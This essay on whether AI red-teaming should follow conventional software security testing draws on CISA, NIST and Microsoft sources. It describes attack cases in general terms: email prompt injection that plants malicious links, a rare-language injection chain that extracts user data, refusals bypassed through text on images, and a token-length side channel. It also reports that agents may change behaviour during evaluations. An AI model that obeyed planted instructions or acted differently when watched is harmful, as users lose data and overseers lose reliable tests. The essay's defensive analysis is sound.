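# Whether AI systems should be red-teamed with conventional software security methods

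## What an AI system is made of, and the two traditions of testing it

An AI product consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it, and two professions test such products by attacking them. Security testers, whose profession developed around computer networks, attack the whole system to find out what an intruder could do with it. AI evaluators mostly attack the model, sending it text or images to see whether it will produce something its developer did not want. Both groups call their work red-teaming, but the two practices have different origins, and researchers and government agencies disagree about whether the evaluators' work is a branch of security testing or a separate discipline.

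### The layers of an email assistant

An AI assistant might summarise a user's email and draft and send replies. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written by people who test AI products at Microsoft, uses a simple version of such an assistant to illustrate an attack. The assistant's central component is the model, here a large language model (LLM). This is a network, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes text in and returns text. The model cannot open a mailbox on its own.

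When the user asks which messages need an answer today, the surrounding software builds an input for the model. The input starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions about what the assistant is for and what it must refuse. A retrieval component then searches the mailbox and attached documents for relevant passages and adds them. Filters may check both this text and the model's reply. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email as a single stretch of text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that LLMs often have trouble distinguishing instructions from data.

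The rest of the assistant is the kind of software that existed long before LLMs. Tools are functions, such as one that sends a message, that ordinary code runs when the model's output calls for them. An assistant whose model chooses and carries out actions this way is an agent. Permissions determine what a tool can do. If the assistant uses the user's own account, it can do anything on the mail server that the user can. Third-party libraries open the PDF files and decode the images. Hosting consists of the servers that run all this, and the network connections and stored passwords that link one service to another. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) lists many such dependencies, including credentials, containers, logs and deployment pipelines, and points out that an attacker who compromises one of them may compromise the AI system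 as well.

In one of Microsoft's own tests, a fault in a software library opened a way into the hosting layer without involving the model. A generative AI application for processing video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source program for decoding media. The testers scanned the services behind the application, then uploaded a malicious playlist file (a small text file that lists where the pieces of a video are stored) and got back details of internal resources. The old FFmpeg version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which let an outsider make the server send requests from inside the provider's network to addresses the outsider could not reach directly. The provider updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no access to network resources. An email assistant that used the same library to open video attachments could have had the same flaw,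 and questioning the model would not have revealed it.

Conversely, a fault in the model can cause damage outside it. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions (a prompt injection), the assistant puts a malicious link in its summary of the email, and a user who clicks the link has their computer compromised.

### What the different tests are

A *vulnerability scan* is largely automatic. According to the 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the scanner identifies the operating systems and main applications on a machine and matches them against a database of known vulnerabilities. It finds outdated versions, missing patches and misconfigurations. A scan might well have flagged the old FFmpeg, but it would not have detected that an LLM follows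 a scammer's instructions, because that weakness is not tied to a version number in the database.

In a *penetration test*, authorized testers try to exploit weaknesses within an agreed scope, often combining several small ones to gain more access than any single one would give. The test provides evidence that an attacker could use a weakness to achieve something, whereas a scan produces a list of possible weaknesses. NIST's online glossary gives seven differently worded definitions of *penetration testing*, but most describe an active attempt to defeat a system's protections.

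*Cyber red-teaming* starts from the attacker. The official US definition, NIST's *red team* entry, describes an authorised group that emulates a potential adversary's capabilities against an enterprise's security, to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. The target is wider than any one program. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes attempts to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions. A red team working against a law firm that uses the email assistant might start by asking whether a rival could obtain a client's files. It might then try to get them through the assistant, or it might ring the help desk, ask for a new password and never touch the assistant.

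*AI red-teaming* has no definition of comparable standing. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many people think of an AI red team as testers who try to "break" a generative model by making it produce unwanted outputs. For Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, the purpose of AI red-teaming is to go beyond testing the model and emulate real attacks on the complete system. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a November 2024 post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), define it as the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems, which, taken literally, excludes Microsoft's in-house team.

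Automation has further broadened the meaning of "red-teaming". *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) covers algorithmic red-teaming, in which one model generates attacks, the target model responds, and a judge model evaluates the responses. This is very different from examining a system as an intruder would, and it is close to benchmarking, which scores models on a common set of test questions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes the blurred line between red-teaming and benchmarking as a source of confusion about what AI red-teaming is.

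*TEVV* stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, the general framework engineers use to establish that software is fit for purpose. Verification checks whether the software meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. Most of TEVV involves no attacker. For the email assistant, such tests would include checking that summaries are accurate and that the program can handle a mailbox of a hundred thousand messages. Spring and Bawa place AI red-teaming within TEVV for AI, and TEVV for AI within software TEVV, which engineers have used for more than four decades.

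Much of the disagreement over these names concerns whether testers attack the model or the system. Microsoft's testers use "model" for a target that usually sits behind a cloud interface and answers prompts, and "system" for an assistant, plugin or other application with a model built into it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, go further and want red teams to examine a system's whole life, from the decision that AI is the right solution through to retirement, with model tests as a small part of the job. Common practice is narrower. CSET reports that most exercises cover a single model in isolation, which it considers understandable given how little time testers have. For the email assistant, such an exercise would leave out everything from the retrieval component to the servers.

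Testers also differ over which failures count. Spring and Bawa use NIST's definitions, by which *security* is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts meant to harm a system, and *safety* means that a system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. If a scammer gets the email assistant to forward him a contract, security has failed. If the assistant's summary leaves out a hospital's message about a changed dose, safety has failed, even without an attacker. AI evaluators often use "safety" more loosely. At Microsoft it covers generating harmful or illegal content such as hate speech, and the testers play ordinary users as well as attackers. A good part of what AI evaluators look for fits awkwardly under either NIST definition. For example, an innocent question might lead the assistant to write an offensive summary, with no attacker involved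 and no obvious danger to anyone's life or property.

### How red-teaming came to mean prompting

Majumdar and colleagues trace the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term "red team" to the 1960s. Red teams were meant to make planners face an opponent who did not share their assumptions.

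Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set up red teams to assess classified systems by playing the attacker. In the 1990s, organisations hired similar groups, called "tiger teams". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the work broadened from isolated penetration tests to exercises that also included physical break-ins and attempts to deceive staff.

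Microsoft's AI red team was officially established in 2018 and grew out of the company's existing red-teaming work. At first it looked for traditional security vulnerabilities and for ways to make older machine-learning models misclassify their inputs. It still concentrated on application security in 2021. As chatbots and assistants arrived in the following years, tests for harmful content took up a growing share of its work. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products.

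Most people met the term "red-teaming" as a name for prompting a model to misbehave. In August 2023, the White House co-hosted a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of attendees signed up to test eight LLMs from several companies. Participants tried to make a model misbehave, for instance by confidently giving a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or revealing a fake credit card number. Prompting suited a crowd because it needs no access to a model's inner workings. Soon after the event, CSET observed that it had suggested to the public that AI red-teaming is primarily a matter of prompts.

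CSET objected that this usage drops the word's earlier meaning in security. Some experts regard prompt hacking as closer to stress testing than to emulating an attacker, and a definition built on prompts leaves out AI systems that do not take language as input. It also draws attention towards safety and away from issues such as model theft. Judging by what the companies published that year, their own practice was broader than the public image. Google's account included attempts to copy a model and to plant hidden triggers in one.

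Two months after DEF CON, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentions red-teaming eight times. It defined the term broadly, as any structured search for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. Its examples included discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and potential misuse. Both the FFmpeg flaw and a rude summary would qualify. Feffer and colleagues objected that such wording doesn't settle which risks red-teaming can catch or who should take part, and doubted that anyone could build a regulatory requirement on it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Six months later, Majumdar and colleagues still gave almost the same formula as the working definition of AI red-teaming, while complaining that the field had no consensus on scope or criteria.

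### Two communities and three answers

The research literature shows how far apart the two groups have worked. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 69 papers on cyber red-teaming with 99 on AI red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described a red team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported planning with the host before the exercise, scanning, or exploiting the ordinary software around the model. Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since companies publish only part of what they do and Microsoft's team does both kinds of red-teaming. But reporting habits alone are unlikely to explain such a clean split across 168 papers.

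Views differ on whether adversarial testing of AI should become a branch of software security testing or remain separate. Spring and Bawa, writing for CISA, argue that an AI system is a type of software, so its testing belongs within the framework engineers already use for software, with some new tools. Others argue that AI is fundamentally different from software and that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young field, which should have its own testing methods and channels for reporting flaws. Sinha and colleagues want to merge the two practices because a real attacker will use whichever part of the system is weakest. Under their proposal, security teams would take on AI expertise and AI teams would adopt the security profession's procedures.

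## Whether an AI system is software like any other

CISA's answer is yes. The post by Spring and Bawa is short and informal, but its argument breaks down into steps:

1. An AI system is a type of software system.
2. Engineers already have a framework for testing software, namely software TEVV.
3. The features that people cite as peculiar to AI (safety risks, the need to test validity, unpredictable behaviour) are features of all software.
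4. The remaining differences concern tools and technical details, and none is large enough to call for a drastically different approach.
5. Therefore AI TEVV belongs inside software TEVV, and AI red-teaming, as a part of AI TEVV, belongs there too.

It is hard to deny that an AI system is software, since a trained model is a long list of numbers that ordinary code multiplies on ordinary computers. If "software TEVV" just means the testing of software, then testing an AI system is software TEVV, but no tester would have to do anything differently. But Spring and Bawa also urge AI evaluators to use existing software testing methods instead of reinventing them, and they expect companies to save time and money by running one testing process instead of two. Both the advice and the expected savings depend on how much of what software testers have learned carries over to AI.

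The software TEVV framework is also loose, and it has no single manual. Spring and Bawa point to a NIST publication on engineering trustworthy systems, which takes its definitions of verification and validation from an international standard on quality management and its definition of testing from a different standard. Because the framework can accommodate almost any new method, the fact that AI fits inside it is less informative.

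### Therac-25, automatic brakes and the test-oracle problem

Software developers had to worry about killing people long before LLMs existed, which refutes the claim some people make that AI evaluation is special because evaluators must consider safety as well as security. Spring and Bawa give the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine for cancer patients. In 1986 a flaw in its software led to several deaths, without any attacker. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, later adapted to the new risk by updating its approval process, though the old process had not kept the machine out of hospitals.

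The Therac-25 case does not show whether software safety engineers know how to look for the harms that concern AI evaluators. A physicist can compare the radiation dose a doctor prescribed with the dose the machine delivered, but evaluators have no such numbers to compare when an email assistant quietly favours one side in its summary of a dispute. NIST said in Appendix B of *AI RMF 1.0*, its 2023 voluntary framework for managing AI risks, that earlier guidance could not adequately manage harmful bias in AI systems.

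People also argue that AI needs special tests of validity and reliability because a model may do badly in situations unlike its training data. Spring and Bawa reply that automated braking software must also be tested for validity and reliability. It uses sensor readings to help brake when the driver reacts too late, and it has to cope with unexpected pedestrians and slick roads. Its designers consider how the car moves, how likely various outside events are and how much safety margin they need, then test whether their assumptions hold in the real system.

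The brake has a clear standard for a correct result, which a language model often lacks. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres a second, and a dummy appears 30 metres ahead. Ignoring any delay before the brakes act, a car at speed *v* with deceleration *a* stops in *v*²/(2*a*) metres. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 14 metres, and the car should stop well short of the dummy. On a slick road, with a deceleration of 2, it is about 48 metres, and no software can prevent the collision. The same physics gives a lowest possible impact speed of about 31 kilometres an hour, which a tester can compare with the car's actual impact speed.

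A *test oracle* is whatever lets a tester judge whether a program's output is right. The *test-oracle problem* arises when a tester can run a program but has no reliable and practical oracle. Suppose a landlord asks the email assistant for a firm reply to a tenant who is behind with the rent. No formula determines when a firm reply becomes a threatening one. The developer can write a policy against threatening messages, but two careful reviewers may disagree about which messages are threatening. NIST lists this difficulty among the ways AI risks differ from those of traditional software, noting that the "ground truth", or correct answer, may be unavailable or may not exist.

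CISA can reasonably reply that the test-oracle problem is older than modern AI. Nobody can look up the right answer for a program that simulates the climate of 2080, for example. Software testers have developed partial substitutes, such as checking whether outputs relate to each other as they should. A tester who does not know the sine of 37.2 degrees can still check that a program gives the same value for 142.8 degrees. For the email assistant, a tester could change the tenant's name from a man's to a woman's and see whether the tone of the reply changes. This can reveal a bias without anyone defining the ideal reply, but it does not show whether both replies are too harsh.

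Some AI failures have a reliable oracle. For example, testers can check the mail server to see whether an assistant forwarded a contract to a scammer. The lack of an oracle therefore separates judging content from checking actions, which is not the same as the distinction between AI and other software.

NIST deals with the problem partly through definitions. Its *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI TEVV defines "testing" as measuring a characteristic by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure, and lists it as one of many methods of evaluation. It adds that evaluators cannot turn some requirements into testable criteria. On these definitions, a panel that discusses whether the reply to the tenant is threatening is evaluating the assistant but may not be testing it. The panel can still fall under TEVV, though mainly because "evaluation" is a broad word.

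### Rice's theorem, race conditions and sampled outputs

CISA's boldest claim is that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic" and that the variability of AI systems is therefore nothing new. Spring and Bawa support this with a theorem, a class of bug and a particular vulnerability.

Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem concerns what programs do, not how their code is written. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, such as "sends an email to a stranger". The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem for every program. For any program *M*, one can write a new program that runs *M* with its outputs suppressed and then, if *M* stops, emails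 a stranger. The new program emails a stranger exactly when *M* stops, so an algorithm that could detect emailing in every program would also solve the halting problem.

Spring and Bawa conclude from Rice's theorem that nobody can, in general, prove such properties of software ahead of time. The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, and engineers have produced them for compilers and small operating-system kernels. A reader can establish in a minute that a ten-line script with no instruction to send mail does not send mail. The theorem applies to that script and to the most complicated program alike, but that is no reason to think they are equally hard to test.

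The theorem also doesn't explain why models are hard to test, because it is about idealised programs that may run for ever with unlimited memory. A model that reads at most 100 tokens (the word fragments LLMs work with), from a vocabulary of 50,000, has a finite number of possible inputs. A tester could in principle try them all, but there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ full-length inputs. Ordinary software on real computers also has finite memory and far too many possible inputs to try, but a tester can often read the code and rule out whole classes of input at once. Models offer few such shortcuts. Without relying on the theorem, NIST says that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models.

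The flaw in the Therac-25 was a race condition, a bug in which operations happen in an order that the programmer failed to prevent. Suppose a bank account holds £100 and two withdrawals of £60 arrive together. If both processes read the balance before either updates it, both find enough money and the bank pays out £120. The error depends on exact timing, so it may appear once in a million transactions, and Spring and Bawa rightly say that such bugs are hard to reproduce. But the variation is itself the fault, and a lock that makes the second withdrawal wait removes both the variation and the error.

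Developers deliberately make an LLM's output vary. The model computes a probability for every candidate for the next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An assistant might begin a reply with "Thanks" seven times in ten and "Hello" the other three. A tester can turn off the random choice and always take the most likely token, which removes most of the variation but doesn't fix any faults. If the most likely reply to a tenant is a threat, the assistant will now threaten the tenant almost every time.

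Software testers who have looked for race conditions know that one clean run proves little, and AI evaluators can use that experience. But triggering a race condition once reveals a bug for the programmer to remove, while getting one threatening reply from an AI system shows that the probability of such replies is above zero. The developer then needs to know how large that probability is. NIST therefore expects evaluations of AI systems to reveal tendencies or likelihoods more often than definite measures.

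Spring and Bawa also mention cryptography, where engineers create randomness on purpose. That is a closer match for sampling, but a cryptographic program still has a definite test oracle. Whatever key the random generator produces, decrypting an encrypted message with the right key must return the original.

Spring and Bawa describe CVE-2021-23017, a vulnerability in the web server NGINX, in which changing one or a few bytes of network input could give an attacker total control of the machine. Language models can also react sharply to small changes in wording. But the dangerous sensitivity in NGINX came from a specific programming error, whereas a language model is sensitive to wording everywhere because its function is to respond to wording. Sinha and colleagues similarly write that common software vulnerabilities tend to result from isolated mistakes, such as a failure to clean up input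 data, while models routinely fail in ways that people did not predict.

### What is left in dispute

Spring and Bawa concede that AI TEVV and software TEVV differ in tactical and technical details, and claim only that the two are similar at the strategic and operational levels. They do not define these levels, but "tactical" seems to cover tools, applications and benchmarks.

Most of the hard questions in planning a test of the email assistant are tactical in this sense: which messages to try, how often to repeat each one, who will judge the replies and what counts as a pass. CISA's classification settles none of them, and an evaluator who believed that AI needed entirely new methods could accept it and carry on as before. The concession leaves an organisational dispute over whether AI evaluators should share a budget, procedures and management with the people who test other software.

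In 2024, even CISA saw a use for a specialised AI body alongside conventional security testing. It included AI systems in its ordinary red-teaming services and had begun to receive requests for penetration tests of LLMs. It was also a founding member of a taskforce, led by NIST's AI Safety Institute, for testing advanced models in areas of national security and public safety. Through the taskforce, CISA planned to help build new evaluation methods that would fit in with security testing.

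Some evaluators reject the strategic claim as well. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public models, told NIST that AI evaluation "is not limited to TEVV" and mentioned benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. Whether this is a real disagreement depends on the definition of evaluation. NIST defines it as determining how far something meets documented criteria, using a documented method. Benchmarking fits this definition easily, but exploratory red-teaming fits less well because testers looking for harms that nobody has thought of cannot write down all the criteria beforehand.

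### The view that AI differs in kind

Sinha and colleagues summarise the opposing view that each type of red-teaming should concentrate on its own core problems, and that AI should have separate disclosure centres and bug bounties. They cite Julie Peterson's *AI Red Teaming: Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* (2025) for the objection that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on AI red-teaming.

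Peterson works in marketing at TrojAI, a company that sells security for AI models, and her article reports a panel discussion without any measurements. She mainly argues that a model's emergent behaviour (behaviour nobody programmed or anticipated) can cause safety failures even when the code has no flaws. Conventional scanners do not detect contaminated training data or biased outputs. An LLM's behaviour also changes with the conversation so far. She adds that AI red-teaming needs knowledge of linguistics and psychology, and that many successful AI red-teamers are artists and writers. She therefore wants organisations to set up dedicated AI security teams, and calls adapting existing IT or security teams inadequate and potentially dangerous.

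Peterson's view is milder than the one Sinha and colleagues describe, because Peterson would staff the new teams partly with security professionals and have them examine infrastructure and interfaces as well as the model. *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy*, a sponsored column in The Cipher Brief, likewise calls traditional red-teaming inadequate for AI but recommends that a data scientist or AI engineer join the security testers. Both argue for new skills and new tests, which a security department could in principle provide.

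A better argument that AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software starts from how people make them. Programmers write ordinary software in parts and give each part a job. Testers can check each part alone (unit testing) and then check that the parts work together (integration testing). When something fails, they can usually trace the failure to particular lines of code. A model's behaviour results from training on a very large body of data, and nobody assigns jobs to the parts of the network. Researchers can read every number in a model and still be unable to explain an output.

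NIST supports much of this argument, though it does not conclude that AI needs separate institutions. In 2023 it wrote that AI developers could document their practices to the standard expected of traditional software only in the simplest cases, and that even determining what to test was difficult. In its 2025 outline, it says unit and integration testing are often difficult to apply to AI systems or need adapting. A model's unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to work out how the model will affect software built on it. A component that does well in one evaluation may also do worse in use, where people interact with it differently.

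Agents add another difficulty, because a test is informative only if the system behaves the same way in use. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries, including CISA, warn that LLM-based agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. Ordinary software can do this too, as when Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. But someone wrote that code deliberately, whereas an agent may learn the behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

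Sinha and colleagues accept that AI systems are distinctive in the domains where people use them, such as recognising objects or generating text, in their emergent behaviour, and in their opacity. They deny that these differences are reasons for keeping AI red-teaming separate from conventional security testing. On opacity, they point out that testers also face black boxes in ordinary software, such as programs whose source code the vendor keeps secret. The comparison is limited, because a tester can recover such a program's instructions and, with patience, follow what it does, while a model's developer already has all its parameters and still cannot follow it in the same way.

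Their historical argument is stronger. Cyber red teams adapted to the internet, cloud services and networked household devices, each time imposing some structure on the new technology and changing their own methods. These precedents show that the profession can learn, but they are weaker evidence that security testers will cope equally well with behaviour that comes from training. The earlier technologies mainly changed where software ran and what it connected to, while people still programmed its behaviour.

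Sinha and colleagues also argue that even if AI systems differ in kind from other software, their vulnerabilities do not, because an attacker takes the easiest route. This claim about vulnerabilities is hard to reconcile with a later part of their paper, where they describe failure modes "beyond those of traditional software" that require new techniques.

AI may not need its own institutions even if it differs in kind from other software. The FDA regulates both drugs and medical devices, which have much less in common than a chatbot and a mail server. Advocates of separate institutions also need to show that existing ones cannot adapt, and Peterson offers little evidence for this beyond how fast AI is changing.

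### Software as one part of a sociotechnical system

Majumdar and colleagues classify AI systems as *sociotechnical*, meaning that their effects depend on people and organisations as well as on technology. On this view, the software, including the model, is only one part of what a red team should examine. Suppose the email assistant leaves one important message in five hundred out of its summaries. In the first week, users still skim their inboxes and notice the omissions. A year later they have stopped, and the firm loses a client because of a missed message, though the error rate is the same. A test of only the code and the model would give the same result both times, because neither has changed.

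Majumdar and colleagues propose testing at two levels. System-level or "macro" red-teaming covers the system's whole life, which they divide into seven stages. At inception, the red team asks what the system must never do. During design, it considers how users might come to rely on the system too much. Once the system is in use, the team checks whether anyone is monitoring it for gradual declines in performance as real-world conditions diverge from the training data. Model-level or "micro" red-teaming looks for the limits of the model's capabilities and for unusual inputs that expose unexpected behaviour. For the model-level work, they draw on an interview study that catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

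The two levels should inform each other. If system testers learn that staff paste medical records into the email assistant, model testers know to check whether the assistant repeats them. If they find that it does, the system testers have to reconsider who may share an account. Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to look beyond immediate outputs, such as a biased reply, to longer-term effects, such as changes in users' behaviour and in the workforce.

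Majumdar and colleagues agree with CISA that AI red-teaming is part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and they want AI red teams to draw on cybersecurity's decades of experience. But they acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer, because AI systems behave probabilistically and are socially complex.

The sociotechnical view does not set AI apart from other software either, because an important part of it comes from the engineering tradition that CISA wants AI evaluators to learn from. Spring and Bawa cite Nancy Leveson's investigation of the Therac-25. She went on to develop methods of safety analysis that treat an accident as the failure of a whole system of people, machines and procedures. Majumdar and colleagues draw on her book. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend one of her methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis,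 for agentic AI because they consider the traditional analysis of separate components insufficient.

Its main weakness is its breadth. A red team that questions the business case, the users' habits and the rules for storing data does work that also belongs to managers, lawyers and auditors, and it becomes hard to tell when the team has finished. NIST notes that the number of combinations of components and situations grows very quickly, while organisations have limited time and money. Majumdar and colleagues admit that their proposal would be difficult to coordinate and that tools for it still need to be developed.

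### Being software and passing software tests

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the claim that AI is software with the claim that existing software tests are sufficient for it. The first can be true without the second, just as a helicopter is an aircraft but needs rotor tests that aeroplanes don't. Spring and Bawa assert that AI is software, but they accept that the existing tests are not enough, since they ask for new tools and benchmarks. Peterson argues that the existing tests miss important failures, which could be true even if AI is software in every sense that matters to CISA.

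Confusing the claims can lead to bad tests. A security manager who hears that AI is software might order the usual penetration test and consider the email assistant tested, though nobody has checked what it writes to tenants. An evaluator might skip conventional tests after hearing that they are inadequate for AI, and miss an outdated FFmpeg library.

CISA has kept its classification since 2024 but has become more openly doubtful about the available tests. In the May 2026 guidance, CISA and its co-authors call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and tell organisations to handle AI security within established cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. CISA (2026) put alignment with those frameworks first among the recommendations when it announced the guidance. But the agencies write that evaluation methods for agents may be sensitive to minor changes in wording and may only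 partly capture real conditions, which they say makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They still recommend penetration tests and red-team exercises aimed specifically at agents' behaviour, but they do not rely on them to make an agent safe to use. They advise organisations, until the methods mature, to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

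NIST has moved closer to the software framework without withdrawing its list of differences. Its 2025 outline for a standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) follows the structure of an international software testing standard where feasible, and NIST wants the terms to match those used outside AI. It gives "red teaming" as an example of a term that AI practitioners use inconsistently, both with each other and with other fields. It also describes the complexity of AI systems as similar to that of other systems, with features that make it worse, which suggests a difference of degree. On 30 July 2026, NIST had a full public draft of a companion standard on documentation, but still only an outline for TEVV. The eventual TEVV draft will not specify which software tests apply to AI, because NIST plans to write a general framework rather than focus on specific methods.

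## The argument that attackers exploit the whole system

Sinha and colleagues call AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming, and they expect that extending the security profession's existing procedures, tools and institutions to AI will be easier, faster and cheaper than starting over. They base their case on how attackers behave. A thief who wants a law firm's contracts will trick the model or guess a password, whichever works, so a team that attacks only the model, or only the software around it, leaves out methods the thief would consider.

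### From the easiest path to the whole system

The main premise is that attackers take the easiest path to their goal, whichever component it runs through. The easiest path depends on what the attackers want and what they are short of. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analyses a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven automated detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winners, a team of two, sent the detectors only 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42. A contestant working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries, and another team made 9,982, probably by automating the work. An attacker who expects the target to block repeated attempts would copy the winners, while one in a hurry would not. A red team therefore has to decide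 which attacker it is emulating before it can identify the easiest path.

The premise also applies to people who want forbidden content from a model, such as instructions for a crime. Sinha and colleagues repeat the criticism that researchers who study jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse) often ignore other ways to get the same content, such as a web search. A jailbreak that produces the instructions gives the criminal little if a search engine also returns them.

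Sinha and colleagues add that components that are secure individually can be insecure together. Apruzzese and colleagues describe such a case in a system that recognises objects in pictures. The system shrinks each picture before passing it to the model, and an attacker can choose the pixels so that the small version shows something different from the original. The model correctly labels the picture it receives but the system gives the wrong answer, so testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

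Systems made of several agents offer more opportunities for such failures. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn that a minor error in one agent's output can spread when other agents use it as input. They want engineers to assess each agent and the communication between them. The warning is plausible, but they do not measure how often this happens.

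The converse premise is that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they add the right controls. Suppose the email assistant can send messages only to people the user has written to before, and only after the user confirms. A hidden instruction may fool the model as easily as before, but the scammer no longer gets the contract. Facebook's defences against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe from the inside, follow the same principle. One layer looks for automated activity, another checks whether the account got its access legitimately, and a third looks for unusual behaviour. Deep-learning models then examine the content for things like nudity. A spammer has to get past every layer and usually cannot tell which one blocked them.

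If each of four such layers independently missed one spam message in ten, only one in ten thousand would get through. Real layers may share blind spots, which would let more through. Controls also work better on actions than on content, since a rule about who may receive mail does not prevent a misleading summary. Still, if this premise is right, a successful attack on a model does not show that the product is insecure. Testers have to attack the complete product to find out whether its controls work.

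The remaining premise, that cyber red-teaming has absorbed new technologies before, says nothing about which part of an AI system an attacker would choose.

### Evidence from Microsoft's tests and encrypted chats

Microsoft's 80-odd red-teaming operations provide the largest body of practical experience behind the argument. Their clearest example of an attack path that bypasses the model runs through an outdated FFmpeg library.

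In another operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues combined several weaknesses. They used prompt injections in a language that is rare in training data to discover the names of internal Python functions. They then planted instructions in content the system would read, which led the model to write a script that called those functions. Running the script let them extract private user data. The attack required both a model that followed planted instructions and an environment that ran generated code with access to private data. Someone questioning the model in isolation might have found that it was vulnerable to prompt injections in a rare language, but would have had no functions to discover.

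These cases show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they are. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose them to illustrate lessons, and they do not report how many of their operations succeeded through the model, through the surrounding software or through both. They publish the yearly shares of operations that looked for safety and for security problems, but not the shares that found them. Only one of their five detailed case studies, on FFmpeg, depends on a conventional software flaw. The other four concern what models write or draw. In one of these, a model that accepts images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers put the instructions on an image.

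Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attack on encrypted chatbot replies. A chatbot service usually sends a message each time the model generates a token. Encryption hides the text of each message but not its size. Suppose every message contains the whole reply so far, and an eavesdropper on a café's network sees encrypted messages of 200, 204 and 211 bytes. The last two tokens must be four and seven characters long. Weiss and colleagues call this leak the *token-length side channel*. A side channel reveals information through how a system operates, separately from the data it is meant to send.

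Lengths alone do not identify the words. Even if an eavesdropper knows that a sentence reads "She has a ... and a ...", missing a four-letter noun and then a five-letter noun, there are almost 800,000 ways to complete it. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained language models to turn sequences of lengths into sentences. They trained the models on sample replies from the target assistant, because chatbots have recognisable styles and repeat stock phrases, and gave them the previous reconstructed sentence as context. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and correctly inferred the topic of 55%. Of the 16 services Weiss and colleagues list, 11 were vulnerable and three more may have been.

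Prompting the model would not have revealed this leak, because the model was working as intended. The fix is also outside the model. A vendor can pad the messages so that their sizes no longer reveal token lengths. But a conventional network test might have missed the leak too, because the traffic was encrypted. To suspect a problem, a tester had to know both that models generate text one token at a time and that message sizes can leak information. The case therefore supports combining AI and security expertise more than it supports handing AI systems to a conventional security team alone.

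### What phishers do to image classifiers

Microsoft's testers, like Weiss and colleagues, looked for what an attacker could do. Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at what real criminals had done. They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such attacks may be rare, or victims may seldom notice or report them.

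They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to recognise pages that imitate well-known companies' sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for human analysts to check. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to make a model err. In academic work, attackers often create such inputs by computing gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output.

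The phishers seem to have used much simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 25 pages that changed the style of the company's name, 23 with a blurred logo and 20 with cropped images, and some pages left out both the name and the logo. They concluded that the phishers were unlikely to have used gradient computations to make these pages, but said they could not be certain without asking them.

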